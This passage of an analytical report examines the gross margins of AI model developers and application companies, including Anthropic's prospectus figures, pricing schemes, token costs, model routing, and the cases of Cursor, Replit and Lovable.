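| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | 52% |
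| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | 42% |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is a range because Tully gives both 67 cents of revenue per dollar of infrastructure costs and a ratio of 0.69.

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion and its compute expense by $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute expense, compared with an average of 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter. The company attributed the fall in its operating margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, the margin after all compute would have fallen by about eight points, to 44%, instead of by 10 points, to 42%.

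### Estimating Anthropic's margin on serving alone

The 52% and 42% charge customers for the chips that Anthropic's researchers use, including those that train its next models. The margin on serving should be higher because only part of the compute goes to customers:

margin after serving compute = 1 − (share of compute used for customers ÷ compute efficiency ratio)

| Share of compute used for customers | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
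|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 37% | 82% | 78% |

The last row comes from a rough calculation for 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.585 billion, so a gross margin of 40% implies direct costs of about $2.75 billion. Its compute and infrastructure expense was about $7.4 billion. Even if all the direct costs were compute, serving customers accounted for no more than about 37% of that expense.

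That share may well have risen since then, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost four times its revenue in all of 2025. A row between 50% and 75% is at least as plausible as the last row. Serving costs also fell relative to revenue. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, direct costs would have been $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute that quarter, and $10.2 billion in the third, slightly more than its total compute spending.

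The gross margin would be lower than any of these percentages, because other direct costs, such as customer support, still have to be subtracted. Fees to cloud partners would also be subtracted if Anthropic counts them as direct costs, and they could be large. If half of a developer's sales went through partners that kept 20%, the fees would lower its margin by 10 percentage points.

Much higher figures have also circulated, including the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter on the prospectus, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The title does not specify which costs or sales the figure covers. It can't be a margin after all compute costs for any period in the prospectus, because the highest quarterly margin on that basis was 52%.

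The 85% could be a margin on serving. The original prospectus covered the period up to June 2026, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year was $16.3 billion. An 85% margin on that revenue leaves $2.4 billion for direct costs, or 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those months. That share is possible, though it is below the upper limit of 37% for 2025. The 85% could equally apply to one product, to one sales channel or to sales before partners' fees. Without a definition, comparing it with the 40% for 2025 does not show that Anthropic's gross margin more than doubled.

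### Outside estimates

Before the prospectus came out, several analysts tried to estimate Anthropic's margin from other evidence. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) described a model that SemiAnalysis had built up from individual products, price tiers and types of customer. The economist Brad DeLong set out the reasoning as he understood it in a piece with the same title (DeLong, 2026). In his account, the margin on inference rises from about 38% to more than 70% within a year because of faster chips, better software, heavy use of caching and a shift towards more expensive models.

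The prospectus is consistent with this estimate. The starting point of 38% is close to the 40% that Anthropic expected for 2025. A margin of 70% in the second quarter of 2026 is possible only if serving used no more than 62% of compute, which is plausible. For the third quarter the limit is 52%, so the estimate rests on a stronger assumption for that quarter.

The hardware gains behind the estimate come from chips that, according to DeLong, produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as the older H100 at about 70% higher cost. That cuts the cost per token by at least 90%, which alone would have raised a 38% margin to about 94%. An estimate of just over 70% therefore implies that Anthropic still ran much of its work on older chips, that customers received more tokens per dollar, or that the largest gains applied to only some of the work. DeLong also notes that related research by SemiAnalysis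 relies on conversations with vendors and data on card spending, not on audited accounts.

SemiAnalysis forecast that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in profit in the third quarter. Whether that was right depends on the definition of profit. Anthropic had an operating loss, but its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable contributions, was about $2.5 billion.

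Tunguz estimated that Anthropic earned $50 million in revenue per megawatt of computing capacity in 2026, while each megawatt cost $10–15 million. That implies a gross margin of 70–80%. The operating margin was much lower, which he attributes to spending on training and staff.

His figures imply that revenue is 3.3 to 5 times the cost of capacity, but the highest quarterly ratio in the prospectus is 2.08. The two can agree only if his megawatt figure excludes most of the capacity Anthropic uses for research, or if Anthropic pays considerably more per megawatt than he assumed. His result is therefore better read as a guess at the margin on serving than as independent evidence for it.

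### Objections to the accounts

Recording partner sales in full makes Anthropic's revenue look better than it is, and probably its compute efficiency ratio too. In the example of the $100 sale, the ratio is 2.5 with full revenue and 2.0 with net revenue, provided that the partner's fee isn't part of compute expense. If Anthropic's partners kept $1 billion of its third-quarter revenue, recording sales net would lower its margin after all compute from 42% to about 38%.

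Reporting full rather than net revenue can raise or lower gross margin, depending on where the company records the partner's fee. In the example, the margin rises from 50% to 60% if the fee goes into sales and marketing, but falls to 40% if it goes into cost of revenue. An analyst comparing Anthropic with OpenAI should therefore subtract the partners' fees from both revenue and expenses at each company.

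Other critics are concerned about Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google, which sell its models, supply it with computing and own part of it. Before the prospectus came out, Cordle argued in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that Anthropic had to prove its revenue came from lasting business demand and not from credits that cloud companies give their customers. When customers spend those credits on Anthropic's models, the sales look like any others, but they may stop when the credits run out.

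According to Sacra's summary of the prospectus, no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%. A handful of related companies are therefore unlikely to account for most of its sales. Cordle's concern could still be valid, however, because thousands of unrelated customers could all be using credits.

According to OpenAI's accounts, Microsoft and SoftBank, which both own part of the company, provided $1.17 billion of its revenue in 2025, or about 9%. Without that revenue but with the same costs, OpenAI's gross margin would have been 37% instead of 43%. The actual drop would have been smaller, because OpenAI would also have avoided the cost of serving the two companies.

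A supplier that owns shares in a developer might accept a lower price for computing because it expects to gain from the shares. The developer's gross margin would then depend on terms that an ordinary supplier would not offer. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's filings that Anthropic gains access to a credit facility as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This does not show that Anthropic pays less than the market price, but it is a reason to check what each supplier charges.

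DeLong pointed out that other companies own most of the equipment Anthropic uses, so they carry the investment on their own books. He did not think Anthropic's profitability came mainly from flattering accounting, but he asked whether cloud companies and chipmakers would raise their prices to take more of the profit.

Gross margins remain hard to compare when a developer buys its hardware. Suppose a developer pays $40 to rent the computing behind $100 of sales, for a gross margin of 60%. If it instead borrows to buy the same chips, it might record $25 of depreciation and $5 for power and space, which raises the margin to 70%. Interest is deducted after gross profit, so the margin rises by 10 points even if the interest equals the $10 saved. Depreciation also depends on how long the company expects the chips to last. Spreading the same purchase over six years instead of four would cut the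 annual charge from $25 to about $17 and raise the margin to 78%. As Anthropic begins to buy some of its own chips, part of any increase in its gross margin may come solely from the switch from renting to buying.

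## Working out an application company's gross margin

An application company rarely owns chips or trains large models, so its biggest direct cost is usually what it pays a model developer. Its other direct costs include hosting, bandwidth and payment fees, which software companies have always had, as Nicolo points out in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* (2026).

### The direct costs

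This invented company has revenue of $100.

| Direct cost | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Tokens for paying customers, including failed attempts | $35 |
| Hosting | Servers and storage for the product and for anything customers build with it | $8 |
| Agent tools | Web searches, databases and temporary computers on which agents run code | $4 |
| Customer support | Staff and software that help paying customers | $6 |
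| Payment fees | Charges from card processors and app stores | $3 |
| Free users | Model calls and hosting for people who do not pay | $6 |
| Total | | $62 |

Its gross margin is 38%, or 44% if it records the cost of free users as marketing.

The cost of model calls is also hard to forecast. The investment firm ICONIQ's survey, *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), describes a company that budgeted ten cents per run for an automated workflow. The cost rose above $1.50 because the agents kept retrying and correcting themselves. The company used the workflow internally, but an agent sold to customers can exceed its budget in the same way, and the seller bears the extra cost if it has already fixed the price.

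Half of the companies with AI at the core of their product do not track what they spend on model APIs, according to Mavvrik & Benchmarkit's *2025年人工智能成本治理状况研究* (2025), a study of how businesses manage AI costs. If a company records some of this spending as research and development, its gross margin looks higher than it is.

### The developer's margin is part of the bill

The price of a model call covers the developer's compute and the developer's own gross profit:

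price of model calls = developer's direct cost ÷ (1 − developer's gross margin)

Suppose the $35 of model calls in the example cost the developer $14 to serve, giving it a 60% margin. If the developer priced the same calls for a different margin, the application company's margin would change too, even with its other costs fixed at $27.

| Developer's gross margin | Price of the calls | Application company's gross margin |
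|---|---|---|
| 40% | $23 | 50% |
| 60% | $35 | 38% |
| 80% | $70 | 3% |

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the API price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Three weeks later Replit, which sells a tool for building software from a written description, introduced a "Free Mode" that runs on Luna. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the mode requires a paid plan, which costs $20 or $100 a month, but does not use up the plan's allowance. Replit's president said the price cut made the mode possible. Replit can now buy five times as many Luna tokens for the same money, and it passed at least part of that saving on to its subscribers. An OpenAI executive attributed the cut to running the model more efficiently, so OpenAI's margin on Luna may have fallen much less than the price.

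An application company's model suppliers can also be its competitors. Lovable, a rival of Replit, runs on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that all three were releasing their own coding tools. A developer that sells its own tool pays only the compute cost of the model calls, which in the example is $14 instead of $35. With the same other costs, the developer would have a margin of 59% at a price of $100, or could charge about $66 and still match the application company's 38%. This advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because the developer could otherwise sell the same tokens through its API at the full price.

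### How a flat fee can lose money

With a flat monthly fee, revenue per user is fixed but cost is not:

gross margin = 1 − (average cost per user ÷ monthly fee)

Suppose 100 users each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $6 each to serve, and the other ten cost $90 each. Monthly revenue is $2,000 and the cost is $540 + $900 = $1,440, so the gross margin is 28%. The ten heavy users account for 62.5% of the cost.

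| Situation | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light users and 10 heavy users | $2,000 | $1,440 | 28% |
| Heavy users' cost doubles to $180 | $2,000 | $2,340 | −17% |
| 83 light users and 17 heavy users | $2,000 | $2,028 | −1% |
| Half of the light users cancel | $1,100 | $1,170 | −6% |

Heavy users' cost could double because they start giving the product longer tasks, or because the company switches to a model that uses more tokens. The company loses money once each heavy user costs more than $146, even if the other 90 users don't change their behavior. Cancellations are a separate risk because the profitable customers are the ones who use the product least, and they have the least reason to keep paying for it.

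Signing up more customers does not help if the mix stays the same, since a thousand users in the second situation would produce ten times the loss. Real usage can be at least as uneven as this example. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the most expensive 1% of requests each cost at least 28 times as much as the median request.

Meyer argues in *Replit's Existential Problem* that a flat fee can't work for a product like Replit, because a fee high enough to cover the average user of a coding agent would put off too many newcomers. Meyer presents this as an estimate, inferred partly from Replit not offering such a plan. The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion, that a flat fee can work if heavy users are few or their costs are limited.

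### What surveys have found

The venture capital firm Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing AI startups in 2025, including the coding tool Cursor. *The State of AI 2025* (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) calls the fastest-growing companies "Supernovas" and the steadier ones "Shooting Stars".

| | Supernovas | Shooting Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Average gross margin | About 25% | About 60% |
| Annual recurring revenue, year 1 | $40 million | $3 million |
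| Annual recurring revenue, year 2 | $125 million | $12 million |
| Annual recurring revenue per employee | $1.13 million | $164,000 |

Supernovas' gross margins vary widely around the average and are often negative, according to a footnote in Bessemer's slides for the same study, *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025). Bessemer chose these companies for their growth and has invested in some of them, so the figures do not describe a typical AI startup.

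A company with a low margin can still make more gross profit if its sales are much larger. At these averages, a Supernova would make about $31 million of gross profit in its second year and a Shooting Star about $7 million. Ten companies of each kind would have a simple average margin of about 42%, but their combined gross profit would be only 28% of their combined second-year sales, because the Supernovas sell much more.

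ICONIQ's surveys are larger and more recent. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) covers a December 2025 poll of about 300 executives, most of them at US companies with less than $100 million in revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, ICONIQ polled about 305 executives at software companies building AI products. It published the results in July, and SaaStr (2026) gives some of the breakdowns. All the margins are for AI products, not whole companies.

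| Survey and group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected | 2027, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, all AI products | 41% | 45% | 52% | |
| December 2025, applications | 33% | 38% | 45% | |
| Second quarter of 2026, all AI products | | 45% | 53% | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2026, applications | | | | 60% |

The 38% for 2025 is the most useful figure for application companies because executives gave it when the year was almost over. The 60% for 2027 needs more caution because it is 15 points above the earlier projection for 2026, while the gain between 2024 and 2025 was only five points. Executives may have become more optimistic, or the second survey may have included different companies. Infrastructure products, at 67%, are above the overall average of 59%, so either some other kinds of product have much lower margins or the averages cover different sets of respondents.

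SaaStr warns that another figure in ICONIQ's survey, AI's share of revenue, is a self-reported, unweighted average, so a company with $10 million in revenue counts as much as one with $2 billion. If ICONIQ averages margins the same way, its margin figures are a poor measure of how much of customers' total spending becomes gross profit.

The two firms' findings on growth seem to conflict. Bessemer's fastest growers had the lowest margins, whereas ICONIQ's high-growth companies expect margins of 64% in 2027, compared with 58% for the rest. But Bessemer's Supernovas went from nothing to $40 million in a year, and probably few companies in a broad survey grew that fast. ICONIQ's figures are also forecasts, while Bessemer's are actual margins.

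ICONIQ also reports that inference makes up 23% of the total cost of an AI product at companies that are scaling up, while talent makes up 26% and infrastructure and cloud services 17%. A SaaStr headline misreported the inference figure as 23% of revenue. If a product's total costs equal its revenue, inference and cloud take 40% of revenue, which leaves 60% before support and payment fees. If total costs are one and a half times revenue, which is possible for a startup, inference and cloud take 60% and leave 40%.

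### Replit and Lovable

No audited gross margin is available for Replit or Lovable. The published figures come from leaks, analysts and the companies' own executives.

| Company | Period | Gross margin | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 2025 | Between −14% and 36% | Press report |
| Replit | April 2025 | −14% | Analyst estimate |
| Replit | July 2025 | 23% | Analyst estimate |
| Replit | About May 2025 to May 2026 | Above zero | Chief executive's statement |
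| Lovable | Probably mid-2025 | 35% | Second-hand figure |

Replit launched a coding agent in September 2024. According to The Information, the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 million in August 2024 to $144 million in July 2025, but the cost of the models behind the agent reduced its gross margin, which ranged from −14% to 36% during 2025.

Sources disagree about the order of Replit's margins. SaaStr describes a rise from −14% at the start of 2025 to 36% late in the year. Sacra's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* puts the −14% in April, followed by 23% in July. The Information described a sinking margin, which suggests that the 36% came before April. If so, Replit's margin fell by 50 points and then partly recovered, and 36% would be a poor starting point for a forecast. Sacra and The Information give the same low point, but they may have taken it from the same source, so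 the two figures do not confirm each other.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in May 2026 that the company had been "gross margin positive for over a year" (TechCrunch, *Replit's Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal, fighting Apple*). That is compatible with a margin of −14% in April 2025 only if the margin turned positive within a few weeks. His statement is also consistent with a margin of either 5% or 50%. Because Replit has kept growing, the size of the margin makes a large difference in dollars. Asplund (2026), in *Replit passes $500M/year*, estimates Replit's annualised revenue at $525 million in April 2026. On that revenue, a 23% margin would mean annual gross profit of $121 million, and a 36% margin $189 million. The gross margin of about 85% that Asplund also mentions is for ordinary business software, not Replit.

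There is less evidence for Lovable's 35% margin. The figure appears in the summary of an interview about Replit, Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms*. The summary also gives Replit's margin as 23%, which matches Sacra's estimate for July 2025, so the Lovable figure probably dates from around then.

Lovable has grown a great deal since then. Its co-founder Fabian Hedin said in September 2026 that revenue had reached $600 million, according to *Now you can have an agent navigate it* (Constantin, 2026). In November its head of growth put annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, at over $600 million in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), which also mentions 1.2 million new projects a week. That works out at about $9.60 of revenue per new project. For a margin of 35%, Lovable would have to keep its direct costs to about $6.25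 per new project, including the cost of projects that free users start and of older projects that people are still changing or visiting.

Windsurf, another coding tool, had "very negative" gross margins in 2025, according to a person close to the company quoted in TechCrunch's *High costs and thin margins threatening AI coding startups*. The source blamed the high cost of model calls. Coding tools are under particular pressure to offer the newest and most expensive models, because model developers often tune new models for programming and customers notice the difference.

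### Established software companies that add AI

Microsoft's GitHub charged individuals $10 a month for Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers. Press reports cited by SaaStr put Microsoft's average loss at about $20 per user per month in early 2023. The average user therefore cost about $30 a month, for a gross margin of −200%. The heaviest users cost up to $80 a month. These figures are unaudited, and models, prices and usage have changed since, so they don't show Copilot's current margin. They do show that a company with plenty of other revenue can sell an AI product well below cost.

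Such a loss may barely show in the company's total. Suppose a software company earns $900 million from its older products at a gross margin of 80%, and $100 million from AI products at 50%. Its overall margin is 77%. The consulting firm BCG tells established software companies to expect gross margins of 50–60% on their AI business in the short term and to keep separate accounts for it. Separate accounts would make a weak result visible.

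Adding AI to an existing product without raising the price can lower a company's gross margin. SaaStr describes a company in its investment fund, with annual recurring revenue of $100 million, that was planning to spend another $6 million a year on inference to stay ahead of competitors. If revenue did not change, its gross margin would fall by six percentage points.

Losses of that size may be common among companies that use AI heavily. Mavvrik and Benchmarkit found that 84% of companies said AI costs lowered their gross margin by more than 6%, and over a quarter reported a drop of 16% or more. Their example of a product whose margin falls from 80% to 74% shows that they mean percentage points. Businesses that answer a survey about AI costs probably have higher AI costs than average, so Aleph's benchmarks, which show no material fall, are the better guide to the industry as a whole.

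### What makes margins differ among applications

**Tokens per dollar of revenue** matter most for products that consist mainly of model calls. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses 2 million tokens at an average price of $1 per million, model calls cost 10% of revenue. According to ICONIQ's *AI Economics is a Design Problem* (2026), an agent working through several steps can use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chat exchange. For this customer, that increase would raise the cost of model calls to between $10 and $60 a month, or from half the fee to three times the fee. An application that gives short answers to well-paid professionals can therefore have a high margin even if a coding agent using the same model is unprofitable.

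**The share of revenue from ordinary software** also matters, because hosting, storage and similar services have much higher margins than resold tokens. If a company makes 10% on its AI features and 80% on these other services, its overall margin is 24% when the services bring in a fifth of revenue and 45% when they bring in half. Sacra gives a shift toward such services as one reason Replit's margin recovered in 2025.

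SaaStr makes a similar case with Replit's hosting costs but leaves out the cost of AI use. It compares the roughly $4 cost of hosting the average customer's website with a subscription of $20–25 to get a margin of more than 80%. The same subscription includes $25 of credits for AI use. If a customer who pays $25 uses credits that cost Replit $15 in model calls, the margin on that customer after hosting is 24%.

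**Customer type** affects both cost and revenue. Meyer expects people without programming experience to be expensive because they ask the AI to do more of the work. Masad credits these customers for Replit's positive margin because they need a complete service, including databases, security and hosting, and Replit can charge slightly more for it. Both could be right. For example, a beginner who pays $40 and costs $24 in model calls and $3 in hosting leaves a margin of about 33%. A professional who pays $20 for the coding agent alone and costs $15 leaves 25%, despite using far fewer tokens. Sacra adds that non-engineers are less likely to move their finished apps to a large cloud provider, so the hosting revenue may last longer.

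Competition limits what a company can charge any of these customers. Bennett and colleagues describe many Supernovas' products as close to what the underlying model already does, which makes switching easy and pushes prices down towards cost.

Like a model developer, an application company has to decide whether to count the cost of **free use** as a direct cost. If the company with 100 subscribers and a margin of 28% also had 300 free users who cost $1 each, counting them as a direct cost would lower its margin to 13%. Lovable made its chat feature free in September 2026, so this choice could affect its reported margin. Replit has less choice with Free Mode because its users already pay for a subscription, which makes the model calls part of the cost of serving customers.

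## Choosing prices and models to raise an application company's margin

An application company can raise its gross margin by charging more for heavy use or by paying less for model calls. It has to choose how to price the product, how to buy tokens, which model should handle each request, and whether to run its own model. Any of these choices can lower the margin instead, usually because customers use the product differently than the company expected.

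### What to charge for

Take the earlier company with 100 subscribers, of whom 90 cost $6 a month to serve and ten cost $90. If usage stays the same except where a limit restricts it, different pricing methods produce these results:

| Pricing method | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | $2,000 | $1,440 | $560 | 28% |
| $20 fee, with a limit of $30 of direct cost per user | $2,000 | $840 | $1,160 | 58% |
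| $20 fee covering $10 of direct cost, with extra credits at cost plus 25% | $3,000 | $1,440 | $1,560 | 52% |
| Pay per use, at cost plus 25% | $1,800 | $1,440 | $360 | 20% |

Usage limits prevent the worst losses, but they frustrate the people who use the product most. In the example, each heavy user still costs the company $10 more than the fee, so its gross profit would rise slightly if half of them left. But it could lose much more in later sales. Sacra's *Cursor* describes how individual programmers who like the tool persuade their employers to buy it for whole teams, and heavy users are probably the most persuasive.

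Credits bring in the most gross profit here because heavy users pay for what they use. The 52% margin assumes all ten keep buying. Customers often can't tell in advance how many credits a task will take, so they may get an unexpected bill or stop halfway through the work.

A company that charges per use doesn't lose money on any customer as long as its price is above cost, but its margin depends on its markup. A 25% markup gives a 20% margin, and the company would need a 39% markup to match the flat fee's 28% margin. Large markups are hard to justify because customers can look up the developer's API prices. The company also earns less from light users, who pay $7.50 instead of $20. Charging a seat fee plus usage recovers some of that lost profit. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, for example, charges from $20 a month per seat and bills all usage at API rates, according to Sacra.

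A company that charges per result pays for every attempt but collects only for the successful ones:

gross margin = 1 − cost per attempt ÷ (price per result × success rate)

A company that charges $2 per successful result, spends $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time has a margin of 64%. If customers send harder work, the cost per attempt might rise to $0.90 and the success rate might fall to 40%. The company would then lose 12.5 cents on every dollar of revenue. Buyer and seller may also disagree about whether a result is good enough to pay for.

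### Buying the same tokens for less

For the hypothetical company that spends $35 of its $100 revenue on model calls, a 10% volume discount would save $3.50 and raise the margin from 38% to 41.5%.

Developers may ask for a spending commitment in return. A company that pays $31.5 million in advance for tokens with a list price of $35 million saves money only if it uses more than 90% of them. It also loses if list prices fall sharply during the contract, as the price of OpenAI's Luna did in July 2026. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester advises businesses to resist long-term contracts, though mainly because it expects prices to rise as developers stop subsidising usage. A short contract lets the buyer switch sooner whether prices rise or fall, but it doesn't protect against a price increase.

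Developers also charge less for input they have stored from an earlier call. If new input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs a tenth of that, a company that gets 90% of its input from the cache pays an average of $0.38 per million. If the cached share falls to 60%, it pays $0.92. A small change to the company's software can reduce the share this much, because the developer's system can typically reuse a stored prompt only up to the first difference. For example, putting the current time at the top of every prompt would make everything after it count as new input.

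Batch processing is cheaper for work that can wait. If the discount is 50% and a fifth of the company's model spending is on such work, the company saves $3.50, the same amount as with the volume discount. Batching suits jobs like overnight document processing, but many products have little work to delay because their users are waiting for answers.

### Sending easy requests to cheaper models

Anthropic's own models differ in price by a factor of five. Sacra lists these prices per million tokens:

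| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

A task with 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens costs $0.08 on Sonnet and $0.40 on Fable. A company could use software called a router to send 70% of its tasks to Sonnet and the rest to Fable. If Sonnet fails on 10% of its tasks and Fable then completes them, the average cost is:

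0.7 × ($0.08 + 10% × $0.40) + 0.3 × $0.40 = $0.204

That is about half the cost of using Fable for everything. Even if Sonnet failed on 40% of its tasks, the average cost would be only $0.288. Counting only token costs, routing saves money as long as Sonnet fails on less than 80% of the tasks it receives.

Failures also waste customers' time, and some customers cancel. Including that cost gives a much stricter limit:

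highest acceptable failure rate = (expensive model's cost − cheap model's cost) ÷ (expensive model's cost + cost of a failure to the business)

If a failure costs the business an average of $2 in support and lost customers, the limit falls from 80% to 13%. If it costs $10, the limit falls to 3%. A router therefore suits work where software can catch a bad answer before the customer sees it, such as code that has to pass a test. Sending an easy task to Fable by mistake wastes $0.32 each time but doesn't harm the customer.

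Switching models in the middle of a long task can also raise costs, because the new model can't use the old one's cache. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions read about 119,000 tokens from the cache. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, that call would cost about $0.05 on Opus. Moving it to Sonnet would cost about $0.24, because Sonnet would have to read the whole history as new input. Later calls would cost about $0.026 each on Sonnet, so it would take eight more calls to recover the extra cost of switching. An average request in those sessions took only about nine calls in total, so it is usually better to choose the model at the start of a task.

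### Running an open-weight or specially trained model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so other companies can run it and adapt it. An application company can buy access by the token from a specialist provider, or rent servers and run the model itself. Running it requires engineers, whose cost hardly depends on the number of tokens:

break-even volume = monthly fixed cost ÷ (price per token from a provider − own serving cost per token)

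The following examples assume $50,000 a month for engineers and the $16-an-hour server described earlier, which can produce 72 million tokens an hour at full load.

| Provider's price per million tokens | Utilisation | Own serving cost per million | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40% | $0.56 | 114 billion tokens |
| $1.00 | 80% | $0.28 | 69 billion tokens |
| $2.00 | 40% | $0.56 | 35 billion tokens |
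| $0.50 | 40% | $0.56 | None |

If each customer uses 2 million tokens a month, the company in the first row needs about 57,000 customers to break even. A company whose agents use 20 million tokens per customer needs about 5,700. The most common mistake in this calculation is to assume that servers are nearly full all the time, even though demand is low at night and on weekends.

Another mistake is to compare the cost of running an open-weight model oneself with the price of Claude. Sacra notes that Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A company that switches from Claude to a cheap provider may get most of the savings without renting servers. Running the model itself would save more only if it cost less than the provider charges, and providers pool demand from many customers.

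Training a specialised model raises the break-even volume further. If training costs $20 million and the model stays competitive for a year, that adds $1.67 million a month to costs. The break-even volume in the third row would rise from 35 billion tokens to about 1.2 trillion. Gross margin normally excludes training costs, so it could improve at volumes well below that, even while the company was spending more in total.

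### How Cursor changed its prices, models and owner

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, has tried most of these methods. On June 16, 2025, it replaced the 500 fast requests a month in its $20 Pro plan with $20 worth of model use at API prices. Customers complained that they used up the allowance quickly and received unexpected charges. On July 4, Cursor apologised for how it had handled the change and offered refunds for those charges.

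Cursor explained the change by saying that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Under the old plan, $20 bought 500 requests, or four cents each. If a simple request costs four cents and a hard one 40, the new $20 allowance covers 500 simple requests or 50 hard ones. Someone who mostly gave the editor long tasks could therefore get about 90% fewer requests for the same price.

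The change limited Cursor's losses but did not make heavy users profitable. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays $20 for $20 of model calls, so any gross profit has to come from discounts or cheaper models. The Ultra plan, which Cursor introduced the same month, costs $200 and offers 20 times as much usage as Pro, according to Sacra. If that means $400 of model use at API prices, Cursor would need to pay no more than half the list price for tokens to avoid a loss on customers who use it all.

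Cursor's gross margin stayed negative while its sales grew rapidly. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, puts the margin at about −20% but gives no date. Sacra and The Next Web (2026) both describe a slight gross profit by April 2026, so Asplund's figure may come from earlier in the year. On the $4 billion of annualised revenue that Sacra estimates for May 2026, a −20% margin would mean a gross loss of $800 million a year, and a 2% margin a gross profit of $80 million.

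Margins also differ by type of customer. Cursor made a gross profit on large businesses, which provided about 60% of its revenue, but still lost money on individual programmers. If its margin on large businesses was 20% and it broke even overall, its margin on its other customers would be −30%.

The Next Web credits the improvement to Composer, the coding model that Cursor launched in November 2025, and to cheaper models from other companies. This is plausible given the difference in price. Composer 2 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price of Sonnet 5.5. Suppose a company spends all its revenue on model calls and another 20% of revenue on other direct costs, for a margin of −20%. It would break even by moving about 27% of its model spending to a model at a quarter of the price, provided that the cheaper model used no more tokens. Running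 Composer could cost Cursor even less than $0.50 and $2.50, since those are the prices it charges.

Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which saved it the cost of training a general model first. 鲍 (Bao), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work itself. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cites a social media post saying that the next version, Composer 3, is trained from scratch and is about as large as Claude Opus. A model of that size would need far more computing to train, and probably more to run.

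In July 2026, Cursor also launched a router that chooses among leading models to lower costs, according to the job site Simplify. Some customers may object to software choosing the model for them, because PitchBook (2026) attributes Cursor's popularity partly to its support for models from different developers.

SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, agreed in April 2026 to give Cursor computing resources in return for an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14. Cursor (2026) promised customers "more capable models at lower cost" as a result. Cursor's gross margin will be harder to interpret because it will depend partly on what SpaceX charges its subsidiary for computing.

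SpaceX does not report Cursor's results separately. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX owned Cursor for only about seven weeks of the quarter. With revenue of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed roughly $0.5 billion, or 7% of the segment's revenue. SpaceX's first operating profit since its stock-market listing is therefore almost no evidence of whether Cursor makes money.

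### When a supplier becomes a competitor

Anthropic supplied many of the models in Cursor and then launched a rival product, Claude Code, in February 2025. In Cursor's early days, its model calls brought in 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by Bao. Anthropic executives had reportedly told Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor.

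A model supplier that competes with its customers pays less than they do for the same tokens and decides when they get a new model. The market research firm IDC (2026) argued that Cursor's revenue could grow faster than its margin improved, because each additional request still went through expensive outside models.

Cursor kept growing despite competition from Claude Code. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $4 billion in May 2026, even though many programmers posted that they were cancelling. The competition affected its strategy more. In January 2026, Cursor's chief executive called an urgent all-staff meeting and said the company had to develop its own models.

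Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, responded differently: it moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to Sacra, citing a November 2026 Forbes report. Anthropic had released legal plugins in May 2026 that come with ordinary Claude subscriptions of $20 or $100 a month. The contract plugin rates non-disclosure agreements as green, yellow or red and drafts the changes to ask for (Hassid, 2026, *Claude for Legal*).

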